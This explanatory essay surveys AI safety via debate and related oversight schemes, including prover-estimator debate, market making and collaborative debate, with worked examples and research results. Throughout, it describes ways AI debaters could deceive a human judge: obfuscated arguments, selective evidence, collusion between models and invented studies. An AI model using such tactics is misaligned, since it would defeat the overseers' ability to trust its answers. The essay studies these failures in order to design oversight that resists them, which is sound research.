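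Brown-Cohen and Kenton also see a use for Bob after training. A company could train its model through debate, then occasionally run a full debate on the model's answers to look for bad behaviour.

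## Debate rules designed to make honesty the winning strategy

In DeepMind's experiments, the judge read Alice's solution and Bob's critique and formed an overall opinion, which left plenty of room for judge hacking. A more mathematical line of research instead uses rules that make the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge decides only that point.

### Settling a large question with one small check

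Suppose the judge wants to know the sum of a list that is too long to add up, but can look at any single number in it. Alice states a total, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then state a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to her original figure. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge looks it up. If it matches what Alice said, she wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

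Take the list 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2, 8, which adds up to 40. Alice claims that it adds up to 41.

| Numbers in dispute | True total | Alice's total | Her totals for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 40 | 41 | 21 and 20 | Second |
| 3, 6, 2, 8 | 19 | 20 | 9 and 11 | Second |
| 2, 8 | 10 | 11 | 2 and 9 | Second |

The judge looks up the last number, finds an 8 instead of the 9 Alice claimed, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra 1 somewhere else, but two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so Bob always has a wrong half to pick. If her total had been right, she could have given correct figures in every round. A list of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds, and the judge still looks up just one number.

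Bob picked that number out of the whole list because it hurts Alice, so it is an extreme case of filtered evidence. It doesn't mislead the judge, who only needs to check whether Alice's last claim was true, not estimate the total from it. The rules tie that claim to all her earlier ones.

Computer scientists call a set of rules like this a protocol. A protocol is complete if a debater with a true claim can win by being honest, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a debater with a false claim loses to an honest opponent, whatever the debater tries. When chance plays a part, the honest side only has to win more than half the time, because the judge can repeat the debate and accept the majority result. A debater who wins 60% of debates will win the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

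Soundness holds only if the opponent is honest. If Bob were colluding with Alice, he could dispute the first half of the list, which she added correctly, and her wrong total would stand.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an extremely long time.

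Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can, in theory, settle the same questions with only one untrusted machine. But his method needs an exact mathematical definition of the whole question. It fails when the answer depends on a black box, which is a source the judge can consult but not look inside, such as a person's opinion of whether a contract clause is fair. Debate still works in that case, and this is the main theoretical reason for adding a second debater.

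The judge also has very little to read. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the position of a step he says is wrong. In a calculation with about a million steps, the position takes 20 binary digits. The judge reads those and three more, which give the disputed result and the two earlier results it depends on. Doubling the number of steps adds one digit. Like the 2018 theorem, this finding assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

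### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could catch Alice because he could add up each half of the sum himself and see which was wrong. Debaters can't always find an error this way. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

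Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can make an argument whose error her opponent can't locate. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, which seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that F is true if A is. Because F is false, the first claim must be wrong if A is false, and the second must be wrong if A is true. Her opponent, Bob, can't tell which is wrong because he doesn't know whether A is true.

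Alice then defends each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Bob is certain that F is false, but he can give any particular claim only a 0.1% chance of being false. The judge would have to check 973 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

In another example, both debaters can quickly prove that a certain 617-digit number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice says that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could find a factor by repeated halving.

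Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments looked much the same. In both kinds, one debater says that every step is probably fine and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument, the debaters had written out about 30 questions and were less than halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest questions, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know much physics.

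In the roof dispute, the builder could correct the homeowner's selection because he had the surveyor's other pages. In these debates, Bob has everything Alice has and every reason to expose her, but neither of them knows the fact he needs. A sceptical judge doesn't help either, because Bob's failure to point to an error would normally suggest that there isn't one, when in this case there is.

The problem is probably common because experts often know things they can't prove step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be rightly confident of an answer. Barnes and Christiano expect AI models to learn a great deal this way, from patterns in data, and a debate that accepts only explicit reasoning can't draw on that knowledge.

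### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a solution in which Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge needs far less. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

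This defeats the argument with 1,024 claims because Bob can go through them one at a time until he finds the false one. A machine now does this work instead of the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when each step has a definite answer, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A person checking a contract written by an AI system would have to read only a few sentences, whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

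The protocol also uses cross-examination, which here means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Barnes and Christiano had used it to deal with ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that the list of eight numbers adds up to 49. She says the numbers up to the fourth add up to 21 and the numbers from the fourth onwards add up to 28. Both figures are correct if each half includes the fourth number, which is a 9. Alice can say the 9 belongs in whichever half Bob disputes. But Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved before he chose a half, which half includes the 9. The copy doesn't know which answer will help, so Alice has to settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting herself.

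People disagree about many steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out those with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a number of people whether they see one. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

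Small errors could still add up over a long argument, so the theorem also assumes that if each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by no more than K points. Under this assumption, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements depends on K² instead of on the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, however, the formula in the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

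The greater limitation is that a complete argument must exist and be short enough to write out. An AI system that submits a large change to a program would have to document why every part of the change works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Halving was attractive because the debaters could skip nearly all of this work.

### Making Alice find the mistake in Bob's estimates

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice can again reveal her argument piece by piece. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which of them is false, only how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A human judge settles the last claim.

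The rewards are zero-sum, and most of them work like bets. If Alice says that Bob's estimate is too low and the claim is true, she gains the difference between his estimate and 1. If the claim is false, she loses an amount equal to his estimate. Suppose one of 1,024 claims is false and Bob can't tell which. He can say that each has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If Alice bets on a random claim that his estimate is too low, she gains 1/1,024 nearly every time and loses 1,023/1,024 one time in 1,024, so on average she gains nothing. Her obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she can't find the flaw either.

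Alice has no human answer to bet on before the last round, so she bets on whether Bob's next set of estimates will contradict his previous one. The stakes rise every round. A dishonest Bob may win some early bets against an honest Alice by repeating false estimates, but eventually he must contradict himself or face the human judge, and Alice then wins back more than she has lost. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, based on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

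Bob can now easily attack a good argument. If it has a thousand steps that must all be right, he can express a slight doubt about each, and Alice may be unable to prove the doubts unreasonable. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can survive some mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a number called ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing as a result.

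Suppose the judge will accept that a drug works if most of 99 papers support it. If the drug's supporters are wrong, some of the papers Alice counts as support must be faulty or report something else. The table shows the minimum number of such papers.

| Papers that Alice says support the drug | Fewest she must be wrong about if her conclusion is false | Chance of catching her by checking one at random | ρ |
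|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

One bad paper overturns a claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99. If it rests on 66, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of them to reach a false conclusion.

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness applies when Alice can correctly answer every question that might come up and her argument has a low enough ρ at every level. Her expected payoff is then at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 1/256. Soundness means that whatever strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average payoff in this example to 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. A developer could therefore judge from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked.

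Reducing the margin takes more computing power. Under the theorem's bound, halving it makes Bob do four times as much work, and splitting each claim into five parts instead of four makes him do ten times as much. The margin must also be small compared with Alice's honest payoff, which shrinks by a factor of ρ with every extra level.

The protocol's soundness, its ability to reject false answers, doesn't depend on Alice having a stable argument. But if she has only fragile ones, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to keep out false ones. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Many correct arguments in physics or law may have no stable version that a layperson could follow.

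The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a false answer to a particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so the theorem treats Alice as committing to a strategy before Bob chooses his. Economists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem of the original 2025 version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

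Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol in *When Debate Fails* by training small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long stories. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6 and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may be too hard for models to learn from. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were short and they never tested obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator to match another AI model's verdicts on the smaller claims, whereas the theorem assumes the estimator learns from the zero-sum bets. The experiment shows that the protocol is difficult to implement, but it is a weak test of the theorem.

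### Rejecting fragile arguments at the start

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol without estimates or bets. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the smaller answers determine the larger one, for example by majority vote. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under that rule, she loses immediately. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument, and she also loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice defends it in the same way. At the last level, a person checks the remaining claim.

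Bob chooses a claim at random, giving more weight to claims that matter more to the conclusion. A standard calculation sets the weights so that, whenever the conclusion is false, he picks a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, equal weights are enough. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, so he can choose without knowing anything about the drug or suspecting any particular paper.

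If Alice's original claim is false, she therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of having to defend another false claim, and the same is true at the next level. Li and colleagues prove that she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this bound is only 1 in 64, but the judge can run the debate many times and reject her answer if she ever loses. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. If every claim rested on 99 papers or other smaller claims, checking the whole argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

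An honest Alice wins every run, provided she can find an argument with a low enough ρ and answer each question in it. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee applies to each question separately rather than on average.

The debate must be repeated if its verdict is to serve as a reward. In the example, a single debate always rewards Alice for a true answer but may also reward her for a false one 63 times out of 64, so she would have very little reason to learn to answer correctly. With 190 runs, a false answer earns the reward at most 5% of the time.

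Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose the argument is fixed, ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, and nobody can predict human judgement without asking. To reach the right verdict 95% of the time, Bob and the judge must consult human judgement at least 58 times between them. In general, this minimum grows in proportion to ρ^d, as does the number of consultations in their own protocol. This is consistent with the result for doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may need to check only one step because Bob has already gone through the whole argument, using his own knowledge of what people would say.

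If an argument is fragile at every level, no new set of rules will make it efficient to check. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about human judgement beyond the fact that debaters can ask for it.

A judge may not need a second debater if the argument's conclusion would survive a small share of wrong judgements. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate relies on two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful, and on rewards that make them compete. They design protocols for a single advocate, in which the judge checks a sample of the judgements and uses mathematical tests to make sure that the advocate isn't changing the rest. In one of these protocols, the number of checks is inversely proportional to the share of errors that the conclusion can survive, so a conclusion that survives 1% needs ten times as many checks as one that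 survives 10%.

This removes the risk of collusion, since there is only one debater. But the advocate and judge must have an exact description of the whole calculation before they start, whereas Li and colleagues' Alice can build her argument as she goes. People rarely have such a description for questions like whether a drug is worth approving.

### Scoring that isn't zero-sum

All of these debate protocols use zero-sum rewards, which give a losing debater a reason to keep arguing. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes a scoring system that would encourage debaters to admit defeat. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points.

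In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Each system has defeated one argument and had one defeated, so both finish with a score of −1.

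The larger penalty matters when a debater is tempted to reply with a lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after any turn, and the opponent will refute the lie if the debate continues. The lie gains 1 point immediately and incurs the penalty 90% of the time. On average, the debater gains 0.1 points by lying if the penalty is 1 point, as in a zero-sum game, but loses 0.8 points if the penalty is 2, and so should concede.

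The same penalty can discourage honest objections. A true objection earns 1 point but then loses 2 if the opponent answers it with a convincing lie, so it is worth making only if the chance of such an answer is below one half. If the chance is higher, Bob does best to say nothing even when Alice's answer is false, and the judge sees the same quick concession as after a true answer. Kovařík had already objected that departing from zero-sum rewards could make debaters overlook each other's mistakes, and Demski agrees that this is a danger unless the debaters already expect each other to be honest.

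Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty in the discussion that followed. If every argument, including the honest ones, has a convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring system based on the judge's opinion can fix that. But if some honest arguments have no convincing reply, an ordinary zero-sum debate already favours honesty. Demski then conceded that the essay didn't make much of a case for the new scoring.

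Demski's rules may still have one advantage, because they let both debaters be honest all the time. In a zero-sum debate with assigned answers, one side often has to argue for something false, so developers can't simply penalise lying. If researchers learned to detect when a model was lying, they could penalise every lie under Demski's rules without stopping the debate.

Zero-sum scoring rules also differ in how well they reward honesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says so, while the other says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The exaggerator then gains about 0.02 points over the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so honesty scores higher on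 average.

### Whether debaters can still select the evidence

These guarantees all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. They offer some protection against filtered evidence, but only where the filtering affects that verdict.

In early versions of their debates, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading when taken together. The rules told the honest debater to dispute one of the claims, but none of them was false. The reporter who names only the three heads out of ten flips creates the same problem, because an opponent who may challenge only those three flips will lose. Barnes and Christiano therefore let either debater also dispute whether the claims made so far supported the answer. Under that rule, the opponent can bring up the seven tails.

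This works only if the opponent knows about the tails. The later protocols also assume that the debaters and the judge have agreed on a sound rule for getting from the smaller answers to the larger one. Suppose they agree that a drug works if most published papers support it, but drug companies have left their failed trials unpublished. Alice can then win honestly, with an argument that passes every check, because most published papers do support the drug. The theorems don't cover evidence selected before the debate began. They also don't cover tampering with the papers, unless the person who makes the final check can detect it.

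Even when the verdict is right, Alice often has several sound arguments to choose from. She might defend a drug's approval by showing that it saves lives or that it is cheaper than the alternatives. Her choice doesn't harm a judge who wants only a yes or no, but a judge who also forms a view of the drug from the debate is relying on her selection. Bob may have no reason to add what she leaves out, because a fact helps him win only if it changes the verdict.

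Holland and colleagues argue that a debater can win with true claims and still influence what else the judge believes by how they select, order and frame those claims. They propose having the opponent check for a consistent slant across several rounds, which makes this harder to do but gives the judge more work.

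## Rewarding an advocate for informing the judge, whichever side it helps

A debater has a reason to mention a fact only if it helps their own side. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed rewarding an AI system for any argument that changes the judge's mind, in either direction. Such a system has no side to defend, so it can earn reward by arguing for an answer and then against it.

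Tirole's single investigator also earned a reward for a change in either direction, but neglected one side because a second fact could cancel the first. Hubinger's scheme rewards each change separately, so a fact that cancels an earlier one earns a reward too.

### Paying for each change of mind

The scheme uses two AI models, a forecaster and an arguer. The forecaster predicts the probability that a human judge will give to "yes" after hearing all the arguments. The arguer then writes an argument to move that forecast as far as possible. The forecaster reads it and makes a new forecast, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. Finally, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability.

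The arguer's reward for each argument is the distance the forecast moves. The forecaster's penalty for a forecast p depends on the judge's final probability, p*:

penalty = −p* × log(p) − (1 − p*) × log(1 − p)

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the forecast starts at 0.8. The arguer points out that the trial ignored patients who dropped out, and the forecast falls to 0.3. The arguer then adds that a later analysis counted those patients and found nearly the same benefit, and the forecast rises to 0.7. Nothing else changes the forecast, and the judge also settles on 0.7.

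| | Forecast | Arguer's reward | Forecaster's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 0.8 | – | 0.64 |
| After the objection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| After the rebuttal | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

The forecaster's penalty is lowest when its forecast matches the judge's final 0.7, so it learns to expect the rebuttal. On similar questions, it should learn to start near 0.7 and stay there when it reads the objection, so the objection earns the arguer nothing. After training, the developer discards the arguer and keeps the forecaster, which ideally gives the answer the judge would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

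The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker quotes prices and traders profit from news that will move those prices. If no possible news would move a price, the price already reflects all of it. Hubinger also describes a version for questions with many possible answers, in which the arguer can make a case for any of them. A debate between two systems, by contrast, covers only the two answers they choose.

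### Why the process has to run until nothing matters

If the process stopped after the objection, the judge would finish near 0.3, and training would teach the forecaster to predict what people believe after hearing only some of the arguments. Stopping is safe only when no remaining argument would move the forecast. A fixed number of rounds can't ensure this, because some questions need more rounds than others.

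Some judges may never settle. Suppose a judge goes to 0.3 after every objection and back to 0.7 after every reply, however many they hear. With a fixed number of rounds, the judge's final answer depends on who speaks last. If the process is equally likely to stop after an objection or a reply, the forecaster's best prediction is 0.5. That forecast could stay the same while the judge keeps changing their mind, and a user couldn't tell it from a forecast of 0.5 based on evenly balanced evidence.

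The arguer must also maximize only its next reward, which Hubinger calls being myopic. In the example of ten coin flips with three heads and seven tails, suppose the forecaster takes each flip at face value. Revealing all ten at once moves the forecast for the heads-biased coin from 0.5 to 0.06 and earns 0.44. An arguer that maximizes total reward can instead earn 1.44 for the same information by alternating heads and tails until the heads run out and then revealing the remaining tails.

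A myopic arguer would start with all seven tails, because they move the forecast furthest in one step. It would then reveal the three heads, correcting the filtered evidence the judge saw first. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar for information that changes your mind, but Christiano rejected the idea because the liar could profit by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger thinks myopia can prevent this and may be easier to verify than the kind that debate needs, but admits that training alone doesn't guarantee myopia.

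### Forecasting the judge instead of the truth

In the discussion of the proposal, Rohin Shah pointed out that the judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments they see. A debate judge, by contrast, only has to decide which side is right about one small point.

Suppose someone flips 1,000 coins and 700 land heads. The judge can look at only ten coins, and estimates the number of heads by adding the heads they have seen to half the number of coins they haven't seen. Even if all ten coins show heads, the judge's estimate is only 505. A good forecaster of the judge's estimate will therefore say about 500, even if it knows that 700 coins landed heads.

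Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the forecaster's answers to smaller questions. To show that a list of eight numbers adds up to 40, the arguer could report that the forecaster gives 21 for the first half and 19 for the second. The judge only has to add those two figures. If the forecaster is right about short lists, this makes it right about longer ones too.

Shah objected that this requires the judge to trust forecasts they can't check, and that claims can end up supporting each other in a circle. For example, the arguer could defend the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by citing a forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that forecast by citing the first claim. Adding up a list of numbers avoids this because each step uses a shorter list, but many questions have no obvious smaller version. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out the circularity when the circle is short.

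Shah also doubted that training would ever reach the ideal outcome. Once the forecaster predicts the judge's final answer at the start and never changes its prediction, the arguer earns nothing, so it would do better to choose its arguments at random and keep the forecaster from knowing what the judge will hear. Hubinger answered that a truly myopic arguer would take the forecaster as it is and wouldn't try to keep it uncertain. Shah thought ordinary training might not produce such an arguer, and they didn't settle the question.

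### Cooperation and false arguments

The rewards aren't zero-sum, so the forecaster and the arguer can both gain when the judge is misled. One reader imagined an opening message that pushes the judge to an extreme answer and persuades them to ignore everything that follows. The arguer would earn the largest possible reward, and the forecaster would then predict the judge perfectly. The forecast would stop changing, so the process would appear to have worked. The reader added that debate has a similar weakness.

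The two models could also cooperate without fooling the judge. If the judge will finish at 0.7, the forecaster could alternate between 0.6 and 0.8. This raises the forecaster's penalty by less than 0.03 a round on average and earns the arguer 0.2. Two copies of one model that cared about their combined score would gain from this. Training each model only on its own next score removes that reason to cooperate, so this is another way the proposal depends on myopia.

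False arguments are a problem even without cooperation. An arguer could invent a study that moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.3, then expose the invention and move it back, earning 0.8 without telling the judge anything true about the question. Hubinger proposes letting each new arguer question a saved copy of the previous one and inspect its internal reasoning. If this reliably exposes lies, the forecaster learns to expect that and stops reacting to the lies. Hubinger acknowledges that a false argument could still win if people found it more convincing than every correct reply.

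### Paying after all the evidence is in

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows how rewarding informants for immediately changing a belief can discourage them from providing context. In its example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a second fact puts the first in context and lowers the estimate to 20%. An informant who speaks only once moves the estimate by 30 points if they give just the first fact, but by only 10 points if they give both.

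They propose instead to wait until nobody has anything to add, then calculate how much each contribution improved the judge's decision, given everything the judge now knows. Suppose separate informants supply the two facts, and the judge scores each estimate by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the outcome. If the final belief is 20%, the informant who moved the estimate from 10% to 40% made it worse and loses 0.07 points, while the one who supplied the context gains 0.13.

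Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that any fixed number of AI systems could collude to maximise their total reward, because this game isn't zero-sum either. They therefore propose always leaving open the chance that another system will join and expose the others. In theory, the first system then does best by giving information that no other system can gain reward by challenging.

This can also keep a system from making a correct argument. If an objection that is easy to produce seems to refute the argument, and answering the objection would take more effort than the reward justifies, the first system expects to lose the exchange and doesn't make the argument. The judge then keeps a mistaken belief that the systems could have corrected.

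*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) separates payment for evidence from payment for forecasts, and traders can submit either evidence or forecasts. Evidence reduces the amount at stake on later forecasts, and the trader who submits it is paid based on that reduction. For example, if the market is at 50% and new evidence lowers the stake from £100 to £90, the trader earns about £7 whichever outcome occurs. When an outside event settles the question, traders do best by submitting all their evidence, including any that goes against their own forecast.

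The guarantee is weaker when the submitted evidence has to settle the question, because traders can then affect the result by withholding evidence. Hossain and colleagues limit this by drawing the winner in a lottery that depends only loosely on the evidence. Suppose the market compares two AI models using 100 test questions, and one trader has ten of them. If withholding those ten should shift the trader's belief about the result by no more than 0.05 in total across the two outcomes, then by their formula a model that answered every question correctly would beat a rival that answered none correctly only 62% of the time. A user can ignore the lottery and read the evidence, but the theorem assumes that traders may withhold evidence but never fake it. Hossain and colleagues leave fakes to an AI judge, whose rulings traders can dispute by putting up a stake.

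### Tests of market making

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) built a small working version without the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tried a simplified version on 16 language models, also without training. The same model played both parts, giving a probability and then arguing for changing it. The exchange stopped after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The questions covered common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and ethics.

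Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of each model's last answer with that of its first. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The GPT and Llama models gained about 3 and 5 points on questions about misconceptions, but lost about 1 point on questions about justice. Results for single models varied widely. Llama 70B gained 17 points on misconceptions, while gpt-oss-20B became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more from its own starting point.

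These results are weak evidence about the original proposal. The model gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a person's, and some of the gain may have come from having several attempts at each question. The stopping rule was also loose. A model that answered 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would count as settled, even though its answer had just switched sides and might still be changing. Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles acted in good faith and didn't test deceptive arguers.

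### Debaters who work together

In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) keep two debaters but ask them to help the judge find the truth. They tested this by having the judge decide whether each of GPT-4's responses to maths, fact-checking and general-knowledge tasks contained an error.

When the debaters competed, they misread the task in their own favour, made overconfident claims and drew attention to side issues. One debater, for example, told the judge that including the cost of a scooter was unnecessary. More rounds made the verdicts worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the messages becoming less informative.

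In ColMAD, a collaborative version of debate, two different models first answer separately and debate only if they disagree. Each still defends an assigned answer, but is instructed to supply what the other has missed and adopt the other's good points. Software checks quotations against the original text. Each debater must also name one way its own argument could be wrong and give its confidence, and the instructions discourage repetition.

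The table gives scores averaged over ten runs, on a 100-point scale that rewards finding errors more than avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair was also the judge. In the consensus version, the debaters try to agree with each other.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
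| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration clearly beat competition, but its advantage over a single model was small and disappeared in one pairing. The scoring also favors methods that flag errors often. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a judge that called every response wrong would score about 89, higher than any method in the table. On a score that weights missed errors and false alarms equally, that judge would get about 77. In a single run, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama got 76, and GPT-4o-mini alone got 75.

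Competitive debaters scored lower than collaborators partly because the set-up had them argue about every response, even when they had initially agreed. Letting them skip the responses they had initially agreed on raised their scores, but they still did worse than the collaborators. A separate rater found that competitive debaters made the largest share of claims that the evidence contradicted, and collaborators the largest share that it supported.

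Removing the quotation checks, confidence estimates and self-audits lowered the average score only from 86.2 to 85.6 in one comparison. Using different models mattered more. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, collaboration scored 80.9, less than the 82.2 the model scored alone. This is a drawback for AI oversight, where the debaters are often copies of one model.

### A reward that needs the answer

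Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for collaboration. Under their assumptions, a judge facing competitive debaters can do no better than ignore the debate, while collaborators can provide useful information. But the proof compares the worst outcome of competition with the best outcome of collaboration, and it defines the collaborators' reward as the information their messages give about the true answer.

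An overseer can't calculate that reward without knowing the answer. The experiments avoided the problem by instructing the debaters to collaborate rather than rewarding them for it. In DeepMind's training experiment, similar instructions to be honest made little difference once the reward favoured attacking. Developers could train collaborators on questions with known answers, but the behaviour might not carry over to harder ones.

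The obvious substitute, rewarding both debaters for reducing the judge's uncertainty, gives them a reason to leave some mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and one debater makes a false claim that leaves the judge 90% sure of the wrong answer. The judge's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, just as it would if the judge were 90% sure of the right answer. If the other debater exposes the claim and the judge returns to 50%, the uncertainty rises again and both debaters lose 0.53. Under market making, the same correction would earn 0.4, and in a competitive debate it would help the debater who made it win.

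## Several AI providers competing to advise one user

In the designs so far, a court, a company or a developer could choose how to reward the advocates. Someone who asks several companies' AI models for advice can't do this, because each company builds its model to serve its own aims. The user can only compare the models and decide what to do.

Economists study such situations with the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which an advocate commits in advance to a way of producing information, and the judge knows what it is. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that implicates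 all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent, and so judges 70 of the 100 defendants correctly, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that, under general conditions, an advocate who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to disclose can do as well as one who commits in advance.

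### When opposed advisers have to reveal everything

Suppose a defence lawyer can run further tests on the 60 defendants the prosecutor has implicated. A test that proves just one defendant guilty leaves 29 guilty people among the other 59, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant, which leaves 29 guilty people among 58, so the judge convicts all 58. As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one of the lawyers gains by revealing a little more, so the only equilibrium is full disclosure.

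In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. An adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. If each adviser can also bring about any more informative outcome alone, an outcome isn't stable when any adviser would prefer a more informative one. In their paper on the two drug companies, they show that this ability is exactly what is needed to ensure that colluding advisers never reveal more than competing ones, whatever the advisers want. The drug companies lacked it, because each could publish information only about its own drug. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies a related model in which each adviser discloses the quality of its own proposal. Advisers reveal more as rivals join, but they approach full disclosure only as the number of rivals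 grows without limit.

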